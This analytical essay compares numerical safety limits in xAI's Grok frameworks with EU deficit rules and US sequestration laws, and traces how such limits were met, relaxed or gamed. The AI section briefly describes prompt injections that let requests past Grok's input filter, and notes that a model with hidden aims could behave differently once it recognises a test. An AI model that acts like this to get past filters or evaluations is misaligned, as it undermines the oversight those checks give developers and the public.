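Two of the six results on the original test were well over the limit. This is non-enforcement as the term is used here, because xAI published both the limit and the results and released the models anyway.

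### What a score of 0.49 can show

Grok 4.1's thinking mode passed by one percentage point. If the 1,000 questions are a sample of all the questions that MASK's makers might have written, the standard error of a measured rate p is

√(p × (1 − p) / 1,000).

With p at 0.49, the standard error is √(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000), or about 0.016. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 0.46 to 0.52, so it includes the limit of 0.50. A model whose true rate was exactly 0.50 would score 0.49 or less about a quarter of the time. xAI would have needed a score below about 0.47 to be confident that a model was under the limit.

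The framework did not mention sampling error. If xAI meant the limit to apply only to these 1,000 questions, then 0.49 passes, and the only noise comes from the model answering differently on different runs. But a limit is supposed to apply to how a model behaves in general, and 1,000 questions are too few to distinguish 0.49 from 0.51 for that purpose.

A score just under a limit is suspicious but does not prove gaming. Economists can check whether deficits cluster near the EU's 3% limit because they have many years of figures from many countries. xAI published only six comparable scores, and a company determined to game the test probably would not have published 0.72 and 0.63. The increase from Grok 4's 0.43 to 0.49 is harder to attribute to chance because it is 2.7 times the standard error of the difference. xAI wrote that honesty training had reduced Grok 4.1's lying, but gave no figure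 for the model without that training.

### Restricted requests

The second limit is harder to check because the questions are private, but xAI published error rates for Grok 4.1's input filter, a separate model that blocks requests for restricted knowledge before Grok sees them. The filter missed 3% of the biology requests and none of the chemistry requests, both within the 5% limit. When testers added prompt injections (text meant to trick the filter), it missed 20% of the biology requests and 12% of the chemistry requests.

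The framework did not specify whether the limit applied under attack. Grok itself may also refuse requests that the filter misses. For the whole system to stay under 5% under attack, Grok would have had to answer fewer than a quarter of the biology requests that got past the filter and fewer than about two-fifths of the chemistry requests. xAI did not report what share Grok answered, so the results do not show whether Grok 4.1 complied.

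In the same card, xAI admitted a mistake in its earlier ones. Its broader test of harmful requests contains prompts in six languages, but the earlier results covered only the English prompts. Those results, which stood uncorrected for three months, showed Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 each answering 0% of the requests. With all six languages included, Grok 4.1 answered 7% in thinking mode and 5% in non-thinking mode. Because these figures are for a different model, the language error may not explain the whole difference.

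### How the numbers disappeared

In the version dated 30 December, xAI (2025) kept the wording of both limits but retitled the document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It had revised the document to comply with California's SB 53, which took effect two days later. That law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, according to the text quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Breaking the limits, which began as a voluntary promise, could now bring a fine.

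The version of xAI (2026) that took effect on 30 June contains neither limit. It refers to "a set of benchmarks" without naming any. xAI now compares each risk with acceptance criteria and "risk tiers" that it does not spell out, then makes the final decision by judging the evidence as a whole, so outsiders can no longer tell what would count as unacceptable. However, xAI must now find the risks acceptable before it continues developing or using a model, not only before deployment.

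xAI gave no reason in the new text. One possible reason is legal. A company that has twice exceeded its own limit has an obvious motive to remove it once the law requires compliance, and "acceptable" risk is much harder to disprove in court than a rate below one half. The new text also borrows its vocabulary from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so xAI may simply have rewritten the document to suit European regulators.

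xAI does not appear to have removed the limits because a new model was about to break them. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), published two weeks later under the company's new trading name, reported that the model refused 97.9% of dangerous requests in biology and 96.7% in chemistry. If the old private test gave similar results, Grok 4.5 would have passed it.

The MASK results are harder to interpret because the test changed twice. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a rate of 0.27 on "a modified version", which it did not describe, and compared that rate with 0.43 for Grok 4, the same figure xAI had reported for the original test. It gave no result for the model's multi-agent mode, in which several copies work together, because MASK's role-playing instructions interfered with the instructions those copies need.

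SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.5 with "MASK-Rectified", a revised test that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and knows it. The dishonesty rate was 0.67%. The revision is reasonable, because obvious role-play doesn't deceive anyone. But without a score on the old test, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the change in scoring. SpaceXAI described the score as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". It dated the card 14 July, after the model's launch, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) had reported on 8 July.

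A month later, SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) stated that the model's dangerous knowledge was below the framework's "safety thresholds". The June framework, which the card cites, gives no such thresholds. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4% on the virology test for which the 2025 draft had suggested a limit of 15%, and SpaceXAI did not publish what score would have been too high.

### Was the number worth having?

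xAI used MASK to judge the risk of losing control of an AI system, and the test is poorly suited to that. It mostly measures whether a model will support a false claim when its instructions push it to, which reveals little about whether the model has aims of its own. A model that did have such aims and wanted to hide them would have every reason to answer honestly in a test. xAI itself conceded that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and a question about mammoths at the San Diego Zoo is not hard to recognise.

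xAI's explanations of its scores support this criticism. It thought Grok 4.20 might have improved because it followed instructions better, and that Grok Code Fast 1 might have done badly because of its training to answer most requests. Neither has much to do with a model escaping human control. The limit would also have been easy to game, since a few sentences in the prompt more than halved Grok 4 Fast's rate in reasoning mode. And even if MASK were a good test of dangerous deception, it would be odd to accept a model that lied 49% of the time.

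The number did make the promise checkable. Anyone could compare the framework with the card for Grok Code Fast 1 and see that xAI had broken its own limit. METR could not tell whether Anthropic's threshold for AI research had been crossed, even from inside the company. MASK is also a public test, so outsiders with access to a Grok model can run it. A developer can train on the published questions, but others can try variations and see whether the score holds up.

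xAI's limit was easy to check, but in 2025 no regulator could enforce it, and the company faced no evident consequences for exceeding it. A public limit like this is useful mainly to someone who can act on a breach. SB 53 gave California some of that power in January 2026, but six months later xAI no longer had a numerical limit to enforce.

### What other companies write

Few other companies have tried numerical limits. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, and it describes only xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, as placing heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Nine of the twelve companies have capability thresholds, most of which are written descriptions rather than numbers.

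The descriptions for biological weapons usually specify who gets help and how much. Microsoft's "high" level covers a model that gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with a science education trying to make a known weapon, or to a specialist with a doctorate trying to make a new one. Google DeepMind refers to help for people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale". G42, an Abu Dhabi company, describes a model that enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, which depends partly on what other tools exist.

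Microsoft says it avoids numbers because qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of these risks is still developing. This is a fair point, as Anthropic's trouble with its biology tests showed. Numbers also go out of date quickly. xAI's example limits for dangerous knowledge and hacking would have been obsolete for Grok 4 within five months. But the flexibility also benefits Microsoft, because it judges its own models.

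The figures companies do give often define the harm they want to prevent. In August 2025 xAI was concerned with events that might cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and in December it adopted SB 53's definition, whose threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Such figures help show which risks a company takes seriously, but they can't serve as tripwires because they are reached only after the harm has occurred.

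The law does not require companies to publish numbers. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds and how they assess them. The EU's code of practice goes further and asks for "measurable" risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches the highest tier therefore has to write a new one, under the same commercial pressure that OpenAI faced over Astra.

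### Magic's trigger

Magic used a benchmark score to decide when to finish writing its rules. Its *AGI Readiness Policy* of 2024 set a trigger of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. If one of Magic's models scored higher than that at the end of training, the company had to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to the policy before releasing the model or doing substantial further development. Like the compute threshold in European law, the score was an easily measured sign that a closer look was needed, though solving half of these problems is not dangerous in itself.

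Other companies' models soon passed 50% on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek reported about 66% for R1 in January 2025. That did not activate Magic's trigger, which applied only to Magic's own models. The benchmark's problem set keeps growing, so a score of 50% may represent a different level of ability from one year to the next.

In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still quoted Magic's policy, in which the company promised to develop detailed tests and gave only "high-level, illustrative" capability levels in the meantime. Perhaps none of Magic's models had reached 50%, or perhaps one had and Magic did not follow through. Outsiders cannot tell which from the policy alone, because Magic measures the relevant score itself.

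## The European Union's deficit and debt limits

Since 1993 the EU treaties have limited government deficits to 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) and public debt to 60%. National statisticians compile the figures, an EU office checks them, and the law provides for fines. The deficit figures are public, whereas only Magic knows whether one of its models has passed 50% on a coding test. On paper, the EU limits are a stronger tripwire than anything in AI policy. Yet by early December 2026 the EU had never fined a country for its deficit, although Bulgaria was close to becoming the first.

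### Where 3% and 60% came from

In 1981 the French president, François Mitterrand, asked his finance ministry for a simple rule to keep the budget under control. The deficit was then about 2.6% of GDP. A limit of 2% would have required painful cuts, so two officials, Guy Abeille and Roland de Villepin, proposed 3%. They did not base the number on economic theory. A decade later the Maastricht Treaty, which created the euro, set the same limit for all member states.

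The debt limit was close to the average debt of the member countries at the time. The two numbers also fit together if economies grow fast enough. If a government runs the same deficit every year, its debt settles at roughly

debt ratio ≈ deficit ratio ÷ growth rate,

where growth includes inflation. With a 3% deficit and 5% growth, debt settles at about 60% of GDP. With 3% growth it settles at about 100%, and a government that wanted to hold debt at 60% would have to keep its deficit to 1.8%. Growth in much of Europe has often been well below 5%, but governments can change the two limits only by unanimous agreement, and they never have.

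The debt limit of 60% of GDP was flexible from the beginning because the treaty accepts a higher debt if it is falling fast enough. Eight of the euro's eleven founding members had debts above 60% when governments chose them in 1998, and Belgium and Italy had about twice that. From 2011, a government above the limit had to close a twentieth of the gap between its debt and 60% each year. For a country with debt of 135%, that meant a cut of 3.75 percentage points a year, which few governments would attempt. The EU has never opened a procedure against a country because of its debt alone, and it dropped the one-twentieth requirement in 2024.

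### From a breach to a fine

Before the euro began, governments had a strong reason to meet the deficit limit, since the others could refuse to admit a country that missed it. Italy cut its deficit from around 10% of GDP in the early 1990s to 2.7% in 1997, the year that counted for entry, helped by falling interest rates and some creative accounting. That incentive disappeared after entry, because nobody can expel a country from the euro. Germany therefore insisted on the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which set out how the EU would police deficits.

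Governments report their figures twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The European Commission, which also enforces the AI Act, can then start the excessive deficit procedure:

1. The Commission writes a report on any country whose deficit is above 3% or likely to be. It can excuse a breach that is small, temporary and exceptional.
2. The Council, which here means the national finance ministers, votes on whether the deficit is excessive.
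3. If it is, the Council sets a path and a deadline for correcting it.
4. If the government falls short, the Council votes that it has not taken "effective action".
5. The Council can then give a euro country formal notice and finally impose sanctions.

The Council cannot fine a country outside the euro, but it can suspend some of its EU funds.

In the original Pact, the main sanction was a deposit that earned no interest and turned into a fine after two years. The deposit was 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which the deficit exceeded 3%, capped at 0.5% of GDP. A country with a 4% deficit would have had to deposit 0.3% of GDP, which for Germany in 2003 was more than €6 billion. But ministers made the decision at each stage, and they might later need leniency for their own countries.

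### France and Germany in 2003

Germany and France ran deficits above 3% of GDP in 2002 and were heading for a third year over the limit. In the autumn of 2003 the Commission asked the Council to find that neither had done enough and to give them formal notice, the last stage before sanctions. On 25 November the proposals failed to win the required majority. Each country was barred from voting on its own case but could vote on the other's. The Council then adopted "conclusions" that put both procedures on hold and asked for smaller deficit cuts than the Commission wanted.

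The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court annulled the Council's conclusions, ruling that the Council could not replace the treaty's procedure with its own or change its earlier recommendations without a proposal from the Commission. But the court also ruled that a failed vote is not a decision it could annul, so the Commission still had no way to make the ministers vote for the next step.

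In 2005 governments loosened the Pact by allowing longer deadlines and telling the Commission to weigh a range of "relevant factors". They also widened the definition of an exceptional downturn, which had usually required output to fall by at least 2% in a year, to include any fall in output or a long spell of weak growth. The change had some merit, since many economists had criticised the old rules for demanding cuts in a recession. But governments had still redefined the rule, and the two largest members benefited right after breaking it. Both countries brought their deficits back under 3%, and the Council closed their procedures in 2007.

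### Spain and Portugal in 2016

After the debt crisis that began in Greece, governments tried to make enforcement more automatic. Under rules adopted in 2011, the Commission had to recommend a fine as soon as the Council found that a euro country had not taken effective action. The fine was normally 0.2% of GDP and took effect unless a qualified majority of ministers voted against it within ten days. A coalition like the one in 2003 could no longer stop the process just by withholding its votes.

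In July 2016 the Council made that finding about Spain and Portugal, whose deficits the year before had been 5.1% and 4.4% of GDP. The standard fine would have been more than €2 billion for Spain and about €360 million for Portugal. But the 2011 rules also let the Commission reduce or cancel a fine if the country gave good reasons. Both governments asked for leniency, the Commission recommended fines of zero, and the ministers agreed in August.

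The voting rule had worked as its designers intended, but it could protect a fine only if the Commission wanted to impose one. Governments had taken discretion away from the ministers and left it with the Commission, which also acted politically. That spring, the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had said it gave France leeway "because it is France".

In March 2012 the Council voted to suspend €495 million of Hungary's EU funds from the following January. The government made further budget cuts, and the Council lifted the suspension in June, before it took effect. This is one of the few cases where a specific threat preceded a specific correction, and it involved a smaller country that relied heavily on EU money.

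### Escape clauses and spending paths

In March 2020, the EU responded to the pandemic by activating a general escape clause that governments had written into the rules in 2011. The clause let every country depart from its normal budget path during a severe downturn. The 3% deficit limit formally remained in force, but nearly every member exceeded it. Few people would have wanted governments to cut spending that spring. However, the EU kept the clause active until the end of 2023, two years after its economy had regained its pre-pandemic size. It cited the war in Ukraine and high energy prices.

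The 2024 rules kept both limits, but the Commission now mainly checks whether each government keeps to an agreed path for "net expenditure". The path covers four years, or up to seven if the government promises reforms and investment. Net expenditure excludes interest, spending funded by EU programmes and the cost of unemployment caused by a recession, and it is adjusted for tax changes. The aim is to judge a government on what it controls, such as new subsidies, and not on a rise in the deficit caused by a recession.

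Governments negotiate these paths with the Commission, so they have some influence over the threshold. *National fiscal plans under the new European Union fiscal rules* (2026) found that the first national plans added up to less fiscal effort across the euro area than the Commission's earlier guidance suggested.

In 2025, the Commission also invited countries to use national escape clauses for defence. These allow extra military spending of up to 1.5% of GDP a year until 2028. Nineteen countries now have this flexibility, according to Anadolu's *AB'de 13 ülkenin bütçe disiplini mercek altında*.

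Belgium shows how far compliance can now diverge from the 3% deficit limit. The Commission forecasts that Belgium's net expenditure will grow by 3.1% in 2027, above its ceiling of 2.5%. Because the government spends roughly half of GDP, the 0.6-point excess equals about 0.3% of GDP. That is within Belgium's defence margin of 0.7%, so the Commission took no further action. The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026) reports that, on unchanged policies, the Commission expects Belgium's deficit to be 5.7% of GDP in 2028, the joint highest in the euro area with France.

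In its assessment of 24 November 2026, the Commission also judged France's draft budget compliant but found the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which have much lower debts, at risk of "material non-compliance". This is logical, since a country can have a large deficit and still be cutting it on schedule, but a voter who knows only the 3% limit could not have predicted either result.

EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026) lists ten of the EU's 27 members as having open procedures that day. The Commission put eight of the procedures on hold: those of Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. It asked the Council to find that the other two countries, Bulgaria and Hungary, had not taken effective action. The Commission had been satisfied with Hungary's efforts as recently as June. Germany and Lithuania also had deficits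 above 3%, but Anadolu reports that the Commission saw no need to open procedures against them for now.

### The proposed fine for Bulgaria

Bulgaria joined the euro in January 2026. Its deficit in 2024, the year that counted for admission, was 3% of GDP, exactly at the limit. According to The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026), the deficit rose to 3.5% in 2025 on Eurostat's first figures, but the Commission treated it as within the limit because of defence spending. By June the Commission was forecasting 4.1% for 2026, and Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, told reporters that defence no longer explained the excess. The Council opened an excessive deficit procedure in July.

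By November the forecast had reached 5%, and the Commission proposed a fine of up to 0.02% of the previous year's GDP. The Council could repeat the fine every six months until Bulgaria took effective action. If the Council approves it, Bulgaria will be the first euro country to pay a fine for its deficit, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported (李, 2026, *保加利亚或成首个因赤字超标受罚的欧元区成员国*). The Council does not appear to have voted by early December.

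The amount is tiny. BlackSeaNews' *ЄС може накласти штраф до 23 млн євро на Болгарію* relays an estimate by Politico of up to €23 million, which implies a GDP of about €115 billion. Bulgaria's forecast deficit exceeds the limit by 2% of GDP, or €2.3 billion, a hundred times as much. Under the 1997 formula, a country with a 5% deficit would have had to deposit 0.4% of GDP, twenty times the proposed rate. (Rabobank, a Dutch bank, describes the maximum under the 2024 rules as 0.05% every six months, which is still far below the old sums.)

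Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, argued that earlier fines were never imposed because they were so large. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its costlier safeguards. A small fine is easier to impose, but a government that considers only the money would rather pay a €23 million fine than make €2.3 billion of cuts.

Radev also called the fine unfair, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). His government took office in May and passed its budget only at the end of July, and other countries with excessive deficits are not reducing theirs. The Commission can answer that Bulgaria's deficit was rising quickly and that it judges each country against its own path. Still, after the treatment of France and Germany in 2003, a first fine for one of the euro's poorest members will look selective whatever its legal merits.

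### Greek figures

Greece joined the euro in 2001 on the basis of its 1999 budget figures. In 2004, after a change of government, Greek officials and Eurostat revised the 1999 deficit from 1.8% of GDP to 3.4%, which was above the limit. Greece had left out some military spending and overstated the surpluses of its social security funds.

It happened again on a larger scale five years later. In the spring of 2009, the government forecast a deficit of 3.7% for that year. Another new government put it at 12.5% in October, and Eurostat's later figures were above 15%. Part of the increase came from a deep recession, but Greece had also misreported its figures for earlier years. By the time other governments knew the true figures, Greece was losing its ability to borrow.

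Eurostat had doubted Greek data for years, but it relied on what national statistical offices sent, and until 2010 governments resisted giving it the power to audit their accounts. Andreas Georgiou, who then took over the Greek office, produced figures that Eurostat accepted but faced years of prosecution at home. In 2017 a Greek court convicted him of breach of duty for not putting the 2009 deficit figure to a vote of his office's board.

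The EU has fined two countries under its budget rules, both for false statistics rather than high deficits. Spain paid about €19 million because the Valencia region concealed health spending, and Austria paid about €27 million because Salzburg misreported its debts. A false figure is easier to punish than a high deficit because no minister wants to defend it and the penalty does not require anyone to cut spending in a recession.

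### Legal ways to meet the limit

Most governments could lower their reported deficits without falsifying anything, because accounting rules leave room for choice. In 1997 France Télécom paid the French state 37.5 billion francs, nearly 0.5% of GDP, to take over its employees' future pensions. The payment reduced that year's deficit, but the state would have to pay the pensions over decades. Italy levied a special "tax for Europe" in the same year and later refunded most of it. Belgium's former telephone monopoly made a similar pension payment of €5 billion in 2003.

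Koen and van den Noord (2004), in *Fiscal Gimmickry in Europe*, catalogued such measures over about a decade. They used logit regressions, which estimate how the probability of an event changes with circumstances, and found that governments were more likely to use gimmicks when the deficit limit was closer to binding. The debt limit had a weaker effect, as expected given its weaker enforcement, and countries with more centralised budgeting used fewer gimmicks. The catalogue leaves out undisclosed tricks and many small ones. Koen and van den Noord quote a retired statistician who recalled of one meeting, "we were discussing a trick and we all knew it".

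Another approach can detect tricks that nobody has disclosed. In principle, a government's debt should rise each year by the amount of its deficit. Any difference is the stock-flow adjustment:

change in debt = deficit + stock-flow adjustment.

Suppose a government borrows €4 billion and gives €1 billion of it to a loss-making state railway. If it records the €1 billion as a purchase of shares, accountants treat it as an exchange of cash for an asset. The reported deficit is then €3 billion, but debt still rises by €4 billion, and the €1 billion difference appears in the adjustment. The adjustment can also have innocent causes, such as changes in exchange rates and genuine investments.

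von Hagen and Wolff (2006), in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, tested whether these adjustments became a substitute for deficits once the EU rules applied. They found that they did, especially for the part of a deficit that comes from a recession, when real cuts hurt most. The result fits a model in which a government weighs the damage to its reputation from creative accounting against the economic cost of obeying the limit.

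Some common ways of calculating the adjustment automatically create a correlation with the budget balance. Calculating the adjustment strictly from its definition weakens the correlation from −0.77 to −0.13 across all 27 members from 1995 to 2024. This does not rule out tricks by particular governments near the limit, but it suggests that the largest claims about hidden deficits are exaggerated.

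Alt, Lassen and Wehner found that countries with less transparent budgets used these methods more before elections and in downturns. According to Public Finance Focus' *Below the line*, the pattern remains if Greece is left out, and the electoral effect was about 1% of GDP. That is large relative to the deficit limit of 3%.

### How often governments comply

The secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, an independent body that advises the Commission, has a database that compares each country's results with the rules. *Numerical compliance with EU fiscal rules* (Larch and Santacroce, 2020) introduced the database with figures for 1998 to 2019. It covers the deficit and debt limits and two other rules, on government spending and on the structural balance (the budget balance after removing the effects of the business cycle). For each rule, it records whether a country met it and by how much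 the country missed or beat it, in percent of GDP.

Governments complied with the rules only about half the time, averaged over countries, years and rules, and some countries complied far more often than others. This measure deliberately ignores the exceptions that the law allows, so it counts some legal budgets as breaches. Belgium's planned spending in 2027, for example, exceeds its numerical ceiling but is legal because of the defence clause. The low rate is also little evidence of what governments would have done without the rules.

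Complying with the limits did not guarantee safety either. Just before the 2008 financial crisis, Ireland and Spain had budget surpluses and debts well below 60% of GDP. But both depended on tax revenue from a property boom, and Ireland's banks had taken risks that the government later had to cover. By 2010 the Irish deficit was more than 30% of GDP. The limits failed to trigger before the crisis, and honest accounting would not have prevented that failure.

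Through the Fiscal Compact of 2012, twenty-two countries tried to build a more automatic response into their own laws, with a mechanism in each country that would start a correction when its budget went off course. Larch, Jankovics and Busse found in *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules* that compliance was better where the mechanism was better designed and the government more effective. Capable governments may be better at both writing and following such laws, so design may explain only part of the better compliance. The 2024 reform left the Compact with no practical effect.

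### Crowding around 3%

A deficit limit can influence governments that never break it. *Bunching at 3 Percent* (Caselli and Wingender, 2018) estimated how deficits in EU countries would have been distributed without the Maastricht limit of 3% of GDP. After the limit was introduced, there were about 20% more annual deficits near 3% than in that estimate. Large deficits became rarer, but so did surpluses.

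The fall in large deficits is the best evidence that the limit restrained governments, but surpluses also fell, which suggests that some governments treated 3% as a target. A finance minister with a deficit of 1% finds it harder to refuse new spending if everybody knows that the EU permits 3%.

These two effects can cancel out. Suppose three countries would have had deficits of 5%, 3% and 0%, and the limit moves them to 3.5%, 3% and 1.5%. The deficits are closer together, but the average is still about 2.7%. Narrowing the range could still be worthwhile, since one country with very high debts can endanger the others in a way that several moderate borrowers do not. But the country that gave up a balanced budget has less room to borrow in the next recession.

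The estimates use reported deficits, so they cannot separate real cuts from accounting. A government that sells a future pension liability to get from 3.4% to 2.9% adds to the crowding just below the limit as much as one that cuts spending. Koen and van den Noord found that governments used accounting gimmicks near the limit, so some of the apparent restraint is probably not real.

### The case for a limit that governments often break

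Defenders of the EU rules argue that fines are the wrong measure of success, because governments dislike the scrutiny that comes with a procedure and may fear how investors will react. By one estimate, euro-area governments that were under a procedure while drafting a budget reduced their deficits by an average of 0.46% of GDP, which is substantial compared with a 3% limit. But a procedure begins when a deficit is unusually high, and such deficits tend to fall anyway as the economy recovers. The effect of the procedure is difficult to separate completely from that of the recovery.

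Bulgaria offers some support for the defenders. Radev dismissed the €23 million fine as financially "symbolic" but complained about the harm to the country's reputation, and said the opposition was using it with great enthusiasm. His government's 2027 budget would reduce the deficit from about 5% of GDP to 4.2%, still well above the limit, and the government might have made some of those cuts without a procedure. But the Commission had given the opposition a public number, an outside judgment and a fine to campaign on.

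## Automatic spending cuts in the United States

In the EU, finance ministers have a say before any government pays a fine. By contrast, several budget laws passed by the US Congress since 1985 require the president to cut spending according to a formula if a budget figure crosses a set limit. The cuts go ahead unless Congress passes another law to stop them, which it has done many times.

### Gramm–Rudman–Hollings

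The federal deficit was about 5% of GDP, or $212 billion, in fiscal year 1985, which ended that September. Congress had to raise the legal limit on federal debt that autumn, and senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached to the bill a plan to balance the budget by 1991. Their law set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero, and left Congress and the president to choose the tax increases or spending cuts to meet it.

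If lawmakers failed to choose how to reduce the deficit, an automatic cut called sequestration would follow. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) describes the procedure. Each August the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the deficit for the coming year. In most years the deficit could exceed its target by up to $10 billion without triggering a cut. If it exceeded the target by more than that, the president had to cut the whole excess, half from defence and half from everything else. Within each half, every programme without special protection lost the same percentage.

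The largest cut the law ever called for was for 1991. The deficit target was $64 billion, and OMB expected a deficit of $147.3 billion. Half of the $83.3 billion excess, about $41.7 billion, had to come from defence programmes and half from other programmes. That meant cutting defence programmes by 34.7% and the others by 31.6%.

The percentages were so high because Congress had exempted Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and much else, and had limited the cut to Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, to 2%. Judging by those percentages, only about $250 billion of spending was subject to the full cut, in a year when the government spent $1,324 billion, according to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2007, Historical Tables*. A programme that Congress had already cut could still lose another third of its funding, while supporters of exempt programmes had little reason to bargain.

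Gramm later testified that nobody had wanted the cuts to happen. The aim was to "have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action". The law also let Congress vote to suspend the targets in a recession, and it provided for suspension in wartime.

### Who may order the cut

The two budget offices could disagree, so the 1985 law had the Comptroller General, head of the government's audit office, set the final figure. The House of Representatives had insisted on this because it thought OMB would favour the president. The president had to carry out the Comptroller General's cuts without changing them.

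Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the law, sued within hours of its signing. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court's majority held that the Comptroller General was performing an executive act in deciding on the cuts, because the decision took judgement about facts and the law's meaning. It also held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, and only Congress could start the process of removing a Comptroller General. Justice White objected in dissent that Congress was very unlikely to remove one in practice. The majority answered that the separation of powers cannot depend on whether an officer is on good terms with Congress.

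The law had a fallback under which Congress would vote on the cuts. Congress did vote in July 1986 to confirm that year's cut, but a response that needs a new vote is no longer automatic. In 1987 Congress restored the mechanism by moving the decision from an auditor to OMB's director, who prepares the president's budget, can be dismissed by the president, and so has a direct interest in the outcome.

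### Targets and results

Congress relaxed the deficit targets in the same 1987 law. President Reagan signed it on 29 September, two days before fiscal year 1988 began, and it raised that year's target from $108 billion to $144 billion. This was redefinition, and a clear case of time inconsistency, because cuts that had looked reasonable in 1985 looked much worse once they were due.

The table gives the targets and cuts in billions of dollars. The actual deficits come from the White House's *Budget Deficits*, and the cuts from Keith's *Budget Sequesters* (2004).

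| Fiscal year | 1985 target | 1987 target | Actual deficit | Automatic cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | – | 221.2 | 11.7, carried out in full |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 149.8 | None required |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155.2 | 20.0, replaced by a budget deal after two months |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 152.5 | None required |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221.2 | 16.1, reduced by Congress to about 4.6 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269.4 | 83.3 threatened, then cancelled |
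| 1992 | – | 28 | 290.4 | Congress had replaced the targets |
| 1993 | – | 0 | 255.0 | Congress had replaced the targets |

The deficit exceeded the target every year, though in 1987 it was within the $10 billion margin. In 1989 it was $16.5 billion over the target, but no cut followed because the law based cuts only on the forecast. Once OMB had declared that a year's target was met, later increases in that year's deficit could not trigger a cut.

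Auerbach (1994), in *The U.S. Fiscal Problem*, expressed this as an equation. If Congress did exactly what the law required, then

actual deficit = target + forecast errors during the year.

So an optimistic forecast could help meet the deficit target as much as a spending cut could, with much less pain. Auerbach cites evidence that the gap between OMB's budget projections and CBO's re-estimates of them widened after the law took effect. Reischauer (1991), then CBO's director, told a House task force that optimistic assumptions and creative accounting had helped politicians "pretend in 1989" that the 1990 deficit would be near $100 billion, when it turned out to be more than twice that. Some of the error was unintentional, since the cost of rescuing failed savings banks surprised most forecasters.

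Moving a payment by a day or two also helped meet the deficit targets. In 1989 the Defense Department moved a payday from the start of fiscal 1990 to the end of fiscal 1989. This shifted the payroll from the 1990 deficit to the 1989 deficit, which nobody was checking any more. A commentary from the time, reproduced by Budget Counsel (2017), suggested paying all federal employees their whole 1990 salaries on 30 September, so that the deficit would "positively melt away".

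According to Auerbach, about half of the deficit reduction under Gramm–Rudman–Hollings consisted of one-time savings, such as selling assets and moving agencies out of the official budget. Governments in Europe later used the same kind of trick to meet the 3% deficit limit. Auerbach also found that before 1985, the average change in policy raised the current year's deficit and reduced later ones. Under the targets, new laws reduced the current year's deficit considerably but had almost no effect on the deficit five years later.

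### The threat in 1990

The law's best result came just before Congress abandoned its targets. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush, who had promised no new taxes, negotiated with congressional leaders from May to September while the $83 billion cut approached. They agreed on tax increases and spending cuts worth nearly $500 billion over five years. Reischauer thought the threat of sequestration was one of the things that kept them negotiating.

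This is what Gramm had hoped for, and it is reasonable to give the law some credit. But the cut was too large to be credible. Reischauer called it "absurdly large", and few members of Congress would have let the armed forces lose a third of the affected spending while the United States was preparing for war with Iraq. The negotiators' package produced real savings and also removed the targets they had missed.

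### Limits on what Congress controlled

The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 put the limits somewhere else. Like the EU's later spending paths, it no longer held legislators to a fixed deficit. It limited two things that Congress decides directly:

- *Annual appropriations.* The law capped the money that Congress votes each year for defence, research, parks and so on. If Congress exceeded a cap, the automatic cut applied only to the category that had gone over.
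- *New laws on taxes and benefits.* Under "pay-as-you-go", or PAYGO, these could not add to the deficit when taken together. A tax cut that cost $5 billion needed $5 billion of savings elsewhere. If costs rose under an existing law, for instance because more people claimed unemployment benefit, nobody had to offset them.

Legislators largely complied for most of a decade. Keith (2002) found in *Techniques for Preventing a Budget Sequester* that the final PAYGO balance showed savings in nine of the eleven years from 1992 to 2002. Automatic cuts occurred only twice, both for 1991. One resulted from a drafting error, which Congress corrected, and the other took $13 from every million dollars in the affected accounts. Congress tightened the rule in 1993 by removing $505 billion of new savings from the PAYGO record so that legislators could not spend them later.

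The deficit fell from $290 billion in 1992 to $107 billion in 1996, and the budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001. It is uncertain how much the 1990 Act contributed, because Congress also raised taxes in 1993, defence spending fell after the Cold War, and the economy grew strongly. The Act's rules did not require any of the growth in revenue, but they stopped Congress from using it for new spending or tax cuts, at least until there was a surplus.

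Auerbach had pointed out the weakness of this design before the surpluses arrived. Under the 1990 Act,

actual deficit = forecast made six years earlier + six years of forecast errors.

No part of the law corrected those errors, which had been large from 1983 to 1993, when revenue forecasts for a typical year were too high by a cumulative $124 billion. In the late 1990s the forecasts were too low, and the deficit disappeared faster than planned. The Act worked well as a rule for legislators' behaviour but was a poor way to reach a particular deficit.

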